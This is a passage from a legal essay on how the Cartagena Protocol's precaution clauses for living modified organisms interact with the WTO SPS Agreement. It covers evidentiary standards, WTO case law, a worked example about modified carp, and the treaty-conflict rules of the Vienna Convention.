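Exporters also argue that if any gap in knowledge justified a refusal, a government could refuse every LMO, including those it objected to only because they competed with local products, since nobody can know everything about a new organism in a new environment. Hill and colleagues make a related argument against requiring complete certainty that an organism is harmless. Such certainty is generally impossible, so every LMO would be refused and there would be no reason to conduct an assessment. They conclude that this version of precaution would make much of the Protocol's decision procedure irrelevant.

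Hagen and Weiner (2000), two lawyers who represented clients at the negotiations, call the wording of the clause complicated and ambiguous in *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety: New Rules for International Trade in Living Modified Organisms*, and expect states to read it narrowly or broadly as their interests require. They write that the clause, read together with the Protocol's objective, arguably allows restrictions even when "the weight of scientific information" suggests that the organisms are safe. They also think that Article 26, on socio-economic considerations, may let a state refuse a GM seed because of its effect on the livelihoods of domestic farmers. The wording mattered beyond crops, since the European Commission had already proposed language based on Article 10 for a treaty on persistent organic pollutants.

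The Protocol has few other safeguards against disguised protectionism. The negotiators considered an article on non-discrimination, which the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity lists among the deleted drafts. Exporters can reasonably argue that the duty to assess risk matters more without such an article, because it requires a government to identify a biological reason for its decision.

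Supporters of a broad right to refuse reply that the stated purpose of the clause already excludes a purely commercial ban. They add that an assessment is an imperfect test of motive, because a government intent on protecting its farmers can commission a respectable study and cite one of the gaps that every such study contains. The Protocol also does not define a "scientifically sound manner", and Mackenzie and colleagues expect states to disagree about what it requires.

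Some of what exporters call protectionism may reflect a different attitude to risk. Hill and colleagues trace part of the dispute to differences in how countries govern. US agencies prefer formal, quantitative assessments because opponents are likely to contest decisions that rest on ambiguous findings. Hagen and Weiner give the example of a federal appeals court that struck down a drinking-water standard for chloroform in 2000 because the Environmental Protection Agency had overridden the best available evidence. Most other countries have a less adversarial system, and Hill and colleagues think that trying to impose one style of assessment on them would look like an attack on how they govern themselves.

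A better sign of protectionism is how a state treats its own products. Article 16(4) applies to any LMO, "whether imported or locally developed". A ministry that banned a foreign sunflower because of gene flow, but approved a domestic one with the same gene for the same fields, would find the difference hard to justify. The objection is a good reason to reject an unlimited right to refuse, but it does not show that a state must approve an organism while a specific and serious question is still open.

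### When the assessment ends in "unknown"

The narrower reading is hardest to defend when a risk assessment reaches no conclusion. Mackenzie and colleagues note that the necessary data may be missing or even unobtainable, and that an assessment may remain inconclusive after the assessors have identified the research they need. In their view, the uncertainty clauses address this situation. If a state still had to approve the organism, or keep asking for data that nobody could supply, Article 10(6) would have almost no effect.

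The narrower reading must therefore allow a ban here. A ban is consistent with its main claim, because the state has assessed the organism and "unknown" is an honest result. Annex III does not prevent a ban either, because its ways of addressing uncertainty are optional and a state need not try each of them before it refuses.

Mackenzie and colleagues take the wider view that Article 10(6) also applies when there is too little information for a risk assessment. This view conflicts less with Article 15 than it seems to, because Article 15(1) requires only the available scientific evidence. A state with limited evidence can meet that standard by going through the steps of the assessment, recording where it had to stop and explaining why. If the notification itself is incomplete, the state can ask for the missing information.

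For seed, the narrower reading permits a ban, conditions or a longer wait, provided that the state has made a genuine attempt to assess the organism and can identify what it still does not know. It rules out a ban with no assessment, and a ban that rests only on the general novelty of genetic engineering. It is unclear on cases where the assessors call the risk acceptable and the minister refuses anyway. Article 10(1) probably does not forbid that decision, but the minister would have to give reasons, and the assessors' uncertainty would support those reasons only if it concerned something that affects the risk.

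## How much evidence a state needs under the Protocol and under WTO law

The two readings of the uncertainty clauses differ first over how much a government must know before it refuses an LMO. No tribunal has ruled on how much evidence Article 10(6) requires, but WTO tribunals have ruled several times on a closely related question under the SPS Agreement, which covers measures that protect human, animal and plant life or health from pests, diseases and unsafe food. Most Parties to the Protocol are also WTO members, so a ministry that bans an LMO may have to meet both standards.

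### The WTO rule and its exception

The SPS Agreement took effect in 1995, and a WTO panel later read it broadly enough to cover most European restrictions on GM crops. Under Article 2.2, a member may apply a health measure only to the extent necessary, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it without "sufficient scientific evidence". In *Japan–Agricultural Products II* (1999), the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, held that "sufficient" requires a rational relationship between the measure and the evidence. Whether one exists depends on the kind of measure and on the quality and quantity of the evidence. The Agreement therefore sets no minimum number of studies.

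Article 5.1 of the WTO's SPS Agreement requires members to base their measures on a risk assessment, and Annex A defines two kinds. For pests and diseases, the assessor must evaluate the likelihood that the organism will enter the country, establish itself or spread, along with the biological and economic consequences. For toxins, additives and similar hazards in food, the assessor must evaluate the "potential" for harm to health. In *Australia–Salmon* (1998), the Appellate Body read "likelihood" as probability and held that a mere possibility of spread was not enough. A government therefore has to show more if it is worried that modified maize seed will cross with wild plants than if it is worried about allergens in maize flour.

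The government does not have to carry out the assessment itself. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the first dispute over the European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, the Appellate Body accepted that a member could rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation, provided the results "reasonably support" the measure. It also ruled that the uncertainty that always remains, because science can never prove a substance completely safe, is not a risk a government can cite under Article 5.1. A member may still decide to accept no risk at all, as the Appellate Body confirmed in *Australia–Salmon*, but it first needs evidence of a real risk.

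Article 5.7 is the exception, for governments that do not yet have the evidence. *Japan–Agricultural Products II* sets out four conditions for using it:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The member adopts the measure on the basis of "available pertinent information", which can include other members' measures.
3. The member seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
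4. The member reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A measure that fails any one of the conditions in Article 5.7 loses its protection. In a case brought by the United States, Japan wanted to keep out the codling moth, a fruit pest, and required exporters to prove separately for each variety of apple, cherry and several other crops that fumigation worked. The United States objected that a treatment that worked on one variety would work on others. The tribunals did not have to decide whether the evidence was insufficient, because Japan had neither sought the right information nor reviewed its rule in time. The studies it had collected did not address whether variety affects the treatment.

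Japan's duty to review the rule began only in 1995, but the Appellate Body found that Japan had taken too long, since the missing data were relatively easy to collect. The time allowed depends partly on how hard the information is to obtain. A government studying how an inserted gene behaves over many generations of wild plants could reasonably expect more time than Japan had.

### Insufficient evidence and scientific uncertainty

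Japan appeared before the Appellate Body again in *Japan–Apples* (2003), over restrictions on American apples meant to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. Among other things, growers had to use disease-free orchards with a 500-metre buffer zone, and inspectors had to visit three times a year. The panel found that ripe apples without symptoms were unlikely to spread the disease and that the restrictions were clearly out of proportion to such a small risk.

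Japan argued in the alternative that Article 5.7 protected the restrictions because some scientific questions remained open despite the research. The Appellate Body rejected this. It held that Article 5.7 applies only when the evidence is insufficient, and that insufficient evidence and scientific uncertainty are "not interchangeable". Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment "in quantitative or qualitative terms". The panel had noted some 200 years of studies and practical experience with fire blight, so an assessment was possible.

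The words "or qualitative" make the test harder for importing states to meet, since a ministry cannot call the evidence insufficient merely because there are no figures. But the Appellate Body accepted that even a more than minimal amount of evidence could be insufficient if it had not led to reliable or conclusive results.

The second hormones case, *Continued Suspension* (2008), addressed when sufficient scientific evidence can become insufficient. After losing the first case, the European Community commissioned new research and in 2003 permanently banned one hormone and provisionally banned five others. International standards already existed for most of the five. The panel reasoned that the evidence behind such a standard could become insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new findings undermined it. The Appellate Body found this too strict and held that a government may act provisionally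 when new evidence from a "qualified and respected" source casts doubt on whether the older research still allows a sufficiently objective assessment.

The Appellate Body added several limits. Scientific controversy does not by itself make evidence insufficient, because assessors can often reach a conclusion while experts disagree. The possibility of further research does not make it insufficient either, since more research is almost always possible. The government also needs some evidence that a risk may exist, even if there is too little to assess the risk. The Appellate Body treated insufficiency as temporary, so the government must make its best efforts to obtain the missing evidence, though it cannot guarantee what the research will find.

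A government's chosen level of protection can also affect whether the evidence is sufficient. A government that accepts less risk than the international standard assumes may need research that the body setting the standard never considered, and the existing evidence may be insufficient. This helps cautious governments in principle, but it has not yet helped them much in litigation. Japan lost both of its cases, and the Appellate Body left the five provisional hormone bans undecided because it could not complete the analysis after overturning the panel's findings.

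### Why "due to insufficient" narrows the gap

Uncertainty alone is not enough under Article 10(6) of the Protocol, just as the Appellate Body held that it was not enough in *Japan–Apples*. The article refers to a "lack of scientific certainty due to insufficient relevant scientific information and knowledge", so a state that relies on it must also show that the information and knowledge are insufficient. Japan could not easily have used Article 10(6) for fire blight, even if apples had been LMOs, because its remaining doubts did not come from a shortage of research.

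The Protocol resembles WTO law even more closely because its negotiators dropped "scientific consensus" from the clause. In *Continued Suspension*, the Appellate Body likewise declined to equate disagreement among scientists with insufficient evidence.

The two tests still define insufficient evidence differently. Under the SPS Agreement, evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate assessment. Under the Protocol, it is insufficient if it leaves the extent of the harm uncertain, which can happen even after an adequate assessment. The sunflower assessment, for example, left open whether the gene's spread would do harm. Article 10(6) plainly covers that result. An exporter could argue that Article 5.7 does not, since there was an assessment. The importing state has the better argument, because an assessment that cannot evaluate the consequences does not meet the definition in Annex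 A.

An importing state that cannot rely on Article 5.7 may still be able to defend a ban under Article 5.1, the ordinary rule. It can do so if the evidence allows a risk assessment and the assessment reasonably supports the ban, even if some uncertainty remains. The state must show some probability of harm, and under Article 5.6 it must not restrict trade more than its chosen level of protection requires. WTO law therefore covers much of what the Protocol handles through its uncertainty clauses under Article 5.1 rather than under the exception in Article 5.7.

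The larger differences concern what the state must do before and after it refuses.

| | Protocol, seed: Article 10(6) | Protocol, grain: Article 11(8) | SPS Article 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Uncertainty about the extent of potential harm, due to insufficient information and knowledge | As for seed | Evidence insufficient for an adequate risk assessment |
| Prior assessment | Required, from the available evidence | Compulsory only for states that made the developing-country declaration | No full assessment, but pertinent information that a risk may exist |
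| Duty to seek more data | None; the state may ask the exporter | None | The importing state must seek it |
| Review | On request, if circumstances change or new information appears | No right to request one under Article 12(2) | The importing state must review the measure without waiting for a request |
| Duration | No limit | No limit | Provisional |

Under the Protocol, an exporter who wants a ban lifted has to produce the missing research. The SPS Agreement requires the importing state to look for it, which is a heavy demand on a country that refused the organism partly because it had few scientists. The state can do this without its own laboratory, by gathering information from international organisations or asking the exporter for specific trials. Either would count as seeking information if it addressed the gap in the evidence.

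The difference grows with time. A ban on seed that was lawful under both treaties in its first year could breach the SPS Agreement by its sixth if the ministry had done nothing. The ban would still comply with the Protocol if nobody had asked for a review. The ministry can avoid a breach by listing the missing information in its reasons for refusal, requesting that information, and setting a date to review the ban, all of which the Protocol permits.

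WTO panels have also disagreed about who bears the burden of proof under Article 5.7, which can decide the case when the evidence is thin. In *Japan–Apples* the panel put the burden on Japan, and nobody appealed the point. The later panel on European GM crops put it on the complaining countries.

### One fish, three states of the evidence

Suppose a company wants to sell fast-growing modified carp to fish farmers in a country where floods often connect fish ponds to rivers. The government fears that escaped carp will crowd out wild fish. Suppose also that the SPS Agreement applies, so that a modified fish can count as a "pest".

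Nobody has tested the modified carp outside the company's breeding tanks, and the company's file describes only the inserted gene and how fast the fish grows. Under the Protocol, the authority must still attempt an assessment from whatever information is available. Mackenzie and colleagues would let it refuse if the attempt failed for lack of information. Böckenförde would let it refuse only if there was some evidence that the harm could occur. Without that evidence, he would let it only extend the deadline.

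The result under WTO law is close to Böckenförde's. The evidence is certainly insufficient, but the government also needs pertinent information that a risk may exist. It may well have some, such as records of ordinary farmed carp escaping in past floods, surveys of what carp eat in the local rivers, or another country's ban on the same fish. With such information, the government could adopt a provisional ban. If its only argument were that the fish is new, the ban would rest on the kind of theoretical doubt that *EC–Hormones* excluded.

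**Few studies.** Two tank experiments show that the modified carp eat more than ordinary carp, and one suggests that fewer of their young survive. Nobody has studied them in a river or a muddy pond. This is the strongest case for refusal under the Protocol, because the authority has identified a possible harm but there is too little research to establish its extent. Both readings of the clause permit a ban.

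Under the SPS Agreement, two tank experiments are probably not enough for an adequate assessment, even a qualitative one, because an assessor has to judge whether escaped fish would establish themselves, and a tank has no predators, floods or seasons. A provisional ban would be defensible, but the government would then have to seek the missing information, for instance by asking the company to run trials in enclosed ponds with local wild fish, and review the ban when the results came in. Further studies of growth in tanks would not satisfy this duty, just as Japan's studies did not, because growth is no longer in doubt.

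**Many conflicting studies.** Ten years later there are thirty studies. About half find that escaped carp die out within a few generations, and the rest find that they persist. Article 10(6) is now harder to use, because the authority would have to trace the disagreement to a gap in knowledge. If the fish persisted only in warm, slow rivers, and nobody had studied rivers like the local ones, the authority could still say that it lacked relevant information.

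Article 5.7 would probably be unavailable as well, since thirty studies should allow an assessment and controversy alone does not make evidence insufficient. The ban might survive under Article 5.1 instead. *EC–Hormones* allows a government to act on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from a qualified and respected source, and here the scientists who expect the carp to persist are not a minority. A ban on that basis would not have to be provisional. Similarly, Article 10(3) of the Protocol allows an authority to prohibit an import after a risk assessment, whether or not Article 10(6) applies.

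So a government with a lot of conflicting research can be safer at the WTO than one with no research, provided that it does the assessment. A credible new study that undermined the older ones could change this. If it showed that all thirty had relied on a method of counting fish that missed most of the young, the evidence might become insufficient under *Continued Suspension*, and a provisional ban would be possible again.

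### The dispute over guidance for assessors

Assessing a modified carp also requires a method that works for modified fish. Lim points out that existing methods were largely meant for crops on land, which leaves gaps for other kinds of LMO. The Parties have argued for more than a decade about whether to write joint guidance to fill these gaps.

In 2012 the Parties commended progress on a general guidance document, with the reservation that it "is not prescriptive and does not impose any obligations on Parties", as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management (Articles 15 and 16)* puts it. Countries then tested the document, and the Third World Network reports overwhelming support for it, particularly from developing countries. But at the Parties' 2016 meeting in Cancún, Brazil and Colombia argued against it, partly because the Secretariat had already published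 it in its technical series.

The Parties turned to narrower topics in 2018. Under a Convention on Biological Diversity draft from that year, a topic had to be a priority for Parties, fall within the Protocol's scope, and pose a clearly described challenge for existing methods. Guidance on engineered gene drives followed. These genetic elements pass to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so they can spread through a wild population. Lim reports that some observers thought the guidance was not precautionary enough. The Parties welcomed it at Cali in October 2024, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024), and set up an expert group to consider what other guidance they needed.

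The group found that seven topics met all the criteria. It proposed guidance on modified fish, microorganisms and algae, and on organisms that carry genome-editing machinery to control pests or pathogens. It also proposed shorter technical notes on long-term and cumulative effects, on LMOs in centres of origin and traditional farming, and on how to turn broad protection goals into measurable ones.

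The Convention's scientific advisory body considered the list in Panama City on 20–24 October 2025. According to Lim, many governments from Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe supported new guidance. Egypt and Mexico welcomed all seven topics, Norway and Morocco favoured fish, and India preferred microbes and algae. Several European countries wanted fewer documents at a time, to limit the experts' workload. Uganda, Zimbabwe and Namibia asked to focus on capacity building instead.

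Panama, the host, opposed any new guidance or expert group. New Zealand and Brazil also opposed further guidance, though Brazil would have accepted an expert group if its value was clear. Lim wants more guidance and blames "a small minority of Parties" for the deadlock.

Brazil objected that a proliferation of guidance would create non-tariff barriers, meaning obstacles to trade other than customs duties. Even if the guidance were voluntary, an importing state could treat each item in it as information that the exporter had to supply, and call the evidence insufficient whenever one was missing. But guidance can also help exporters. A government that had an agreed method for assessing modified fish would find it harder to argue that nobody could assess them, and this would weaken its case at the WTO for a provisional ban.

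Guidance issued under the Protocol would not automatically count at the WTO. Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement requires members to take into account the methods of "relevant international organizations", and the agreement names three sources of standards: the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food, the World Organisation for Animal Health, and the International Plant Protection Convention. The plant convention's standard on pest risk has covered LMOs since 2004. A WTO panel could still treat a method from the Protocol's experts as evidence of what makes an assessment adequate.

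The Panama City meeting ended with most of the text in square brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed on. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms* (2025), the recommendation that the advisory body sent to Yerevan, provided for at most two new guidance documents and listed all seven topics as candidates. That whole paragraph was in brackets, and so was the one that would create a new expert group. The draft instructions for the group nevertheless named microorganisms and fish as its subjects. Governments also disagreed about whether training should draw on all existing guidance or follow the approach in the gene-drive document. They did agree to share experience through the Biosafety Clearing-House and to continue regional workshops on the existing guidance.

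Another bracketed paragraph of the Convention on Biological Diversity text dealt more directly with how much evidence is enough. It invited governments to report on the use of one country's risk assessment data in another. Some wanted to add that a state's acceptance of foreign data was subject to "national evaluation and confirmation of ecological relevance and comparability". That wording would have suited the authority in the maize example, which doubted the company's foreign trials. Exporters have an interest in the opposite rule, since repeating field trials in every market is expensive.

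The Parties settled the matter at Yerevan a year later, but the announcement by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity does not give the terms or indicate whether Panama and the other opponents accepted new guidance. All the guidance proposed in the 2025 draft was voluntary, so adopting it would not have changed the legal test in Article 10(6), though it could have changed how often a government can honestly say that it does not know enough to assess a fish.

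## Which treaty prevails if the Protocol and WTO law conflict

A ban on seed that complies with the Protocol may still breach Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement. If an exporting country complains, the outcome may depend on which treaty prevails. The Protocol's negotiators foresaw this problem and argued over it until the last hours of the Montreal talks. They addressed it in the preamble, but lawyers disagree about what the wording means.

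### The three closing recitals

Recitals are the introductory statements in a treaty's preamble. The last three in the Protocol, as the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity publishes them, concern other treaties:

- agreements on trade and on the environment "should be mutually supportive", for the sake of sustainable development;
- nobody should read the Protocol as "implying a change in the rights and obligations" that a Party already has under other treaties;
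- the recital on rights and obligations "is not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements".

The recital on rights and obligations is a savings clause, a provision that preserves the parties' rights and duties under other treaties. Read alone, it favours exporters, because a WTO member whose rights have not changed can still enforce them in full, and the Protocol gives way wherever it differs from WTO law. But that would seem to make the Protocol subordinate to WTO law, which the last recital says it is not. The recital on mutual support expresses a hope that the two treaties will not conflict.

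*Treaties in Collision?* (Safrin 2003) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Safrin was legal counsel to the US delegation, so she knew the talks well but from one side. The Miami Group of exporters wanted an explicit savings clause. The European Union wanted the Protocol to omit the subject, in which case the Protocol, as the later treaty, would prevail by default. Most governments that shared the EU's position said the Protocol would not change other agreements and there was no need to write this down.

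A middle position followed Article 22 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which preserves earlier rights except where using them "would cause a serious damage or threat to biological diversity". The chair put this into his compromise text at Cartagena in February 1999, and most developing countries accepted it. Under that text, an importing state could have overridden WTO law only by showing serious damage or a threat, which Article 10(6) does not require.

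The United States wanted the clause for two reasons. First, biotechnology covers microbes, medicines, forests and fish as well as crops, so the Protocol could accidentally alter treaties on subjects such as biological weapons and plant pests. Second, it feared that governments would cite the Protocol to favour their own industries or to ban organisms without scientific grounds. No delegation announced such a plan, but Safrin writes that a few privately admitted hoping for some room to avoid WTO duties.

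The first hormones ruling made the dispute worse. The Appellate Body ruled against the European ban in January 1998, less than a month before a negotiating session, and the Americans suspected that the EU now wanted to use the Protocol to reverse its defeat. European negotiators also faced difficulties at home, where the ruling was unpopular and mad cow disease had destroyed much of the public's trust in regulators.

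Negotiators ended the deadlock by adapting three recitals from the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals, which had resolved a similar deadlock in 1998. At Montreal the chair of the group on this issue proposed copying them, and the EU dropped its opposition at the end. The Rotterdam text disclaims any intention "to create a hierarchy" between that convention and other agreements, which excludes both a higher and a lower rank, whereas the Protocol excludes only a lower one. This difference does not establish that the Protocol prevails, because it could still be equal in rank to other agreements, though a supporter of the Protocol could argue that the wording leaves room for it to prevail.

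### The rules of Article 30

The general rules on conflicting treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. Article 30 covers successive treaties on the same subject. Its rules work in this order:

1. If a treaty specifies that it is subject to another treaty, or that it is not to be considered incompatible with it, the other treaty prevails.
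2. Without such a statement, the later treaty prevails between states that belong to both, but only where the two are incompatible.
3. Between a state that belongs to both treaties and a state that belongs to only one, the treaty they share governs.

The WTO agreements date from 1994 and the Protocol from 2000, so the Protocol is the later treaty.

Suppose an importing country that belongs to both the WTO and the Protocol has banned a modified maize seed for six years under the Protocol's Article 10(6). It has never looked for the missing data or reviewed the ban. Argentina and Brazil want to sell the seed there. Both are WTO members, but only Brazil is a Party to the Protocol.

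WTO law governs Argentina's complaint because the WTO agreement is the treaty that the two countries share. The importing country cannot use the Protocol to excuse the breach, and the savings clause does not change this. Safrin makes the same point about the United States, which cannot join the Protocol until it joins the Convention on Biological Diversity. The importing country also has no conflicting duties, because the Protocol allowed the ban but did not require it. Lifting the ban would not breach its obligations to other Parties.

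In Brazil's complaint, both countries belong to both treaties, so the Protocol could prevail as the later treaty. For that to happen, the importing country has to show that the treaties are incompatible and that the savings clause does not make WTO law prevail instead.

Incompatibility is hard to show. Under the strict test that Safrin adopts, treaties conflict only if a state cannot obey both at once. The importing country could have obeyed both, since the Protocol permits follow-up research and review. Safrin notes that Joost Pauwelyn, a specialist in WTO law, objects to the strict test. Under a wider test, treaties also conflict when one allows what the other forbids.

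Even the wider test may not help the importing country. Article 10(6) allows a decision despite uncertainty, but it does not exempt the state from doing research afterwards. The country would have to treat the lack of a research duty in the Protocol as permission to ignore the express duty in the SPS Agreement. Safrin thinks that a state which took precautionary measures without seeking more information would probably breach the SPS Agreement, and her argument on this point is strong.

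The importing country would have a better case if the Protocol had required the ban. A government could claim that Article 16(2), which Mackenzie and colleagues read as a duty to protect, did require it. But Article 16(2) concerns measures based on risk assessment, and a ban that is based on an assessment and goes no further than necessary is also the kind most likely to survive a WTO challenge.

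### Whether the savings clause reverses the order

If a panel found the treaties incompatible, the importing country's case against Brazil would depend on the recitals. Safrin thinks the savings clause triggers the first rule of Article 30, so WTO law prevails. In her view, the clause has this effect even though it is in the preamble, because Article 30 does not specify where such a statement must appear and the Vienna Convention treats the preamble as part of the text for interpretation.

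She explains the last recital using the ordinary meaning of "subordinate", which is to put something in a lower rank or class. A savings clause settles whether earlier duties continue and does not rank treaties by importance. On this view, the last recital reassured environment ministries that their treaties mattered as much as trade treaties, and had no further legal effect.

Those who think the Protocol prevails between its Parties rely on the last recital, in which the Parties expressly refused to lower the Protocol's rank. They argue that a savings clause would lower it, so the last recital and the savings clause cancel out. The Protocol then prevails as the later treaty. Safrin describes this argument and rejects it. Tribunals avoid readings that deprive a clause of meaning, and this reading would produce the opposite of what the savings clause provides.

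Her objection is sound, but her reading gives the last recital little effect. She also does not fully answer a textual argument. Under Article 30, a treaty that is "subject to" another yields to it, and saying that the Protocol is not subordinate comes close to saying that it is not subject to any other treaty. The savings clause also rules out only "implying" a change, so it may not cover a change that the operative articles make expressly. However, Article 10(6) does not expressly cancel the duty to seek more evidence, so this point does not help an importing country.

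Other writers think that the negotiators failed to agree. Safrin lists Hagen and Weiner among those who find the relationship between the treaties unclear. These writers are probably right about the politics, since each side left Montreal with a sentence it could quote. A tribunal would still have to give the recitals some meaning, and the most natural one is that interpreters should avoid finding that the Protocol changes WTO rights, but should not treat it as a lesser treaty.

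The operative text has two further provisions on other treaties. One of them, Article 2(3), protects states' rights under the law of the sea, including freedom of navigation. Safrin attributes this provision largely to the United Kingdom. A supporter of the Protocol could point out that the drafters put that protection in an article but dealt with trade in the preamble.

Article 2(4) allows a Party to take action that is more protective of biodiversity than the Protocol calls for, provided that the action is consistent with the Protocol and "in accordance with that Party's other obligations under international law". Exporters can cite this condition to argue that a strict ban must satisfy WTO law. Importing states can answer that the condition applies only to measures that go beyond the Protocol, and that the Protocol itself provides for refusals under Article 10(6). Article 10(6) does not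 contain the condition, although the drafters included a version of it in Article 26, on socio-economic considerations.

The importing states' answer shows that Article 2(4) does not by itself subject every refusal to WTO law. But it does not show that a refusal is exempt from that law, because states must keep their treaty commitments whether or not each article repeats the duty. Safrin applies this principle to all the Protocol's discretionary provisions, and expects a government with several options to choose one that its other treaties allow.

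### The later treaty and the more specific treaty

Some lawyers give the date of a treaty less weight than Article 30 suggests. The International Law Commission is the UN body that prepared the Vienna Convention. Its *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) contains a study group's conclusions on conflicts between specialised areas of law. According to *ILC Report on "Fragmentation" is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), the full Commission "took note" of the conclusions and commended them to the General Assembly. The conclusions are not binding, but WTO tribunals had often cited the Commission's earlier work.

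The study group thought the preference for the later treaty was strongest when two treaties belong to the same institution or pursue similar aims. Between treaties in different fields, such as trade and the environment, the later date "would not necessarily express any presumption of priority". States should instead try to carry out both treaties as far as possible. This weakens the importing country's best argument against Brazil, that the Protocol is the later treaty.

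The importing country could then argue that the more specific treaty prevails, since the Protocol deals only with LMOs and the SPS Agreement also covers other risks, such as fruit flies and food additives. Brazil could reply that the SPS Agreement is more specific about what a government must do after it restricts trade on incomplete evidence, which is the point in dispute. The International Law Commission offers no general formula for deciding whether date or specificity should count for more. It lists reasons why a special rule may not prevail, including harm to third parties and to the balance of rights in the general treaty.

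Another possibility is to treat the Protocol as an agreement among some WTO members to change the trade rules between themselves. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention permits such agreements if the original treaty does not prohibit them, other members keep their rights, and the change does not undermine the treaty's purpose. The savings clause is a serious obstacle to this reading because it disclaims any change in existing rights. The Appellate Body added another in *Peru–Agricultural Products* (2015), when it held that the WTO's own provisions on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements take precedence over Article 41.

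### The case for reading the treaties together

The question of which treaty prevails arises only if the two conflict. Rivera-Torres (2003), in *The Biosafety Protocol and the WTO*, finds few likely conflicts and lists several other writers who had reached a similar view. She compares the Protocol with the environmental treaties that usually worry trade lawyers: the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste and the convention on trade in endangered species. Unlike those treaties, the Cartagena Protocol does not restrict trade with countries that have not joined. It also never requires a ban, and its trade measures address the harm directly instead of putting pressure on other governments to comply.

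Rivera-Torres adds that the Protocol regulates the organism itself, not how it was produced, and concerns harm in the importing country. Both points matter because of a 1991 dispute over a United States ban on tuna from Mexico, imposed because of fishing methods that killed dolphins. *International Trade Law*, a book chapter on how trade tribunals treat environmental law, explains that the panel ruled that a country could not exclude a product because of how it was made, or use the trade agreement's exceptions to protect life outside its own territory. Later rulings softened this approach, but a ban on maize that might cross with local plants would not have raised either problem even under the 1991 ruling.

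The International Law Commission supports this approach. Under its principle of harmonization, when several rules bear on one issue, interpreters should read them, as far as possible, as "a single set of compatible obligations". In the tuna case, an early example, the United States and Mexico both relied on the endangered species convention, although the complaint was about trade law.

Safrin largely agrees that the treaties are compatible, a milder position than the negotiating history suggests. In her account, without a savings clause some governments would have used the Protocol's ambiguities as cover for arbitrary bans, and the clause serves as a warning against this. But she doubts that omitting it would have changed the result of a case, and thinks that all sides overestimated its importance.

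To test this, she imagines the first hormones dispute with beef from genetically modified cattle. The Protocol would not have helped the EU, because meat is not a living organism. The European ban failed for lack of a proper risk assessment, which the Protocol also requires. She also does not think wording as general as "as appropriate" could override explicit rules on scientific evidence. Her answer is convincing for meat and seed, but less so for grain, where the Protocol does not always require an assessment.

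Reading the treaties together burdens importing states, which in practice have to meet the more demanding rule on each point. The country that banned the maize, for example, must do the follow-up research that only the SPS Agreement requires. The exporter therefore gets most of what it would have gained if WTO law had prevailed.

The Protocol could still influence how a panel applies the SPS Agreement. Article 5.7 gives a government a "reasonable period of time" to review its measure, and the Protocol's preamble recognises the "limited capabilities of many countries". A panel could cite this to allow a poor country more time than Japan received. Safrin also expects the Appellate Body to give the Protocol's requirements significant respect in disputes between its Parties, and finds it hard to imagine a ruling against a country for requiring a risk assessment of imported seed, provided the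 requirement does not discriminate.

Using the Protocol to interpret WTO law is easier in a dispute with Brazil, which has joined the Protocol, than in one with Argentina, which has not. According to the International Law Commission, an outside treaty is particularly relevant if the parties to the treaty under interpretation have also joined it. However, the panel in *EC–Biotech*, the dispute over European restrictions on GM crops, declined to take the Protocol into account because not all WTO members had joined.

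### Where an exporter can enforce its rights

An exporting country is likely to go to the WTO whichever treaty ought to prevail, because the Protocol's procedures are weaker. The Protocol's fifteen-member Compliance Committee, set up in 2004, has a mandate to help governments rather than punish them. It can give advice and ask a government for a plan to correct the problem. The Parties' conference can at most issue a formal caution or publish the case.

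Disputes between states under the Protocol follow the procedure of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which begins with negotiation and mediation. Arbitrators or the International Court of Justice can make a binding decision only if both countries agree to let them. Otherwise, a conciliation commission proposes a solution, which the countries need only consider in good faith. Safrin reports that no country had brought a case under this procedure by 2002.

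| | Compliance Committee | Convention's dispute procedure | WTO dispute settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | A Party affected by another Party's conduct, or a Party with difficulties of its own | A Party in dispute with another Party | Any WTO member |
| Consent needed for a binding ruling | The committee makes no binding rulings | Yes, from both countries | No |
| Strongest consequence | Caution or publication | Binding judgment, if both accept it | Trade retaliation |
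| Open to Argentina or the United States in a dispute under the Protocol | No | No | Yes, but only for claims under WTO law |

*International Trade Law* describes the WTO's jurisdiction over claims under its own agreements as exclusive, compulsory and almost automatic. A WTO panel hears only claims that a country has breached WTO law, so Brazil could not ask it to enforce the Protocol. It is less clear whether the importing country could use the Protocol as a defence. According to the chapter, most scholars allow other treaties only a limited influence on WTO law, but the rules on dispute settlement do not expressly exclude them. Safrin doubts that a WTO tribunal would choose an unusual reading of the recitals that weakened the agreements it exists to apply.

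The WTO's advantage has shrunk since she wrote. The Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, leaving it without the three members that each appeal requires. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which keeps the panel's report from becoming binding. Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Mexico and other members, but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves.

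The United States has the simpler legal claim against a Party that bans its maize, because WTO law binds both countries and the Protocol does not. Yet the importing country could leave the case unresolved by appealing to the WTO Appellate Body, which cannot hear it. Brazil, as a Party to the Protocol, would have to answer the argument that the Protocol prevails, but its dispute with another member of the arbitration arrangement could end in a binding decision.

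Argentina's complaint could also make the argument with Brazil pointless. A ban on modified seed normally covers seed from every country. If the importing country had to lift the ban for Argentine seed but kept it for the same seed from Brazil, it would be treating two WTO members differently, which Safrin thinks would probably breach WTO law. The Protocol's priority between its Parties would therefore matter most when no exporter outside the Protocol had complained.

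### The Doha talks and what would settle the question

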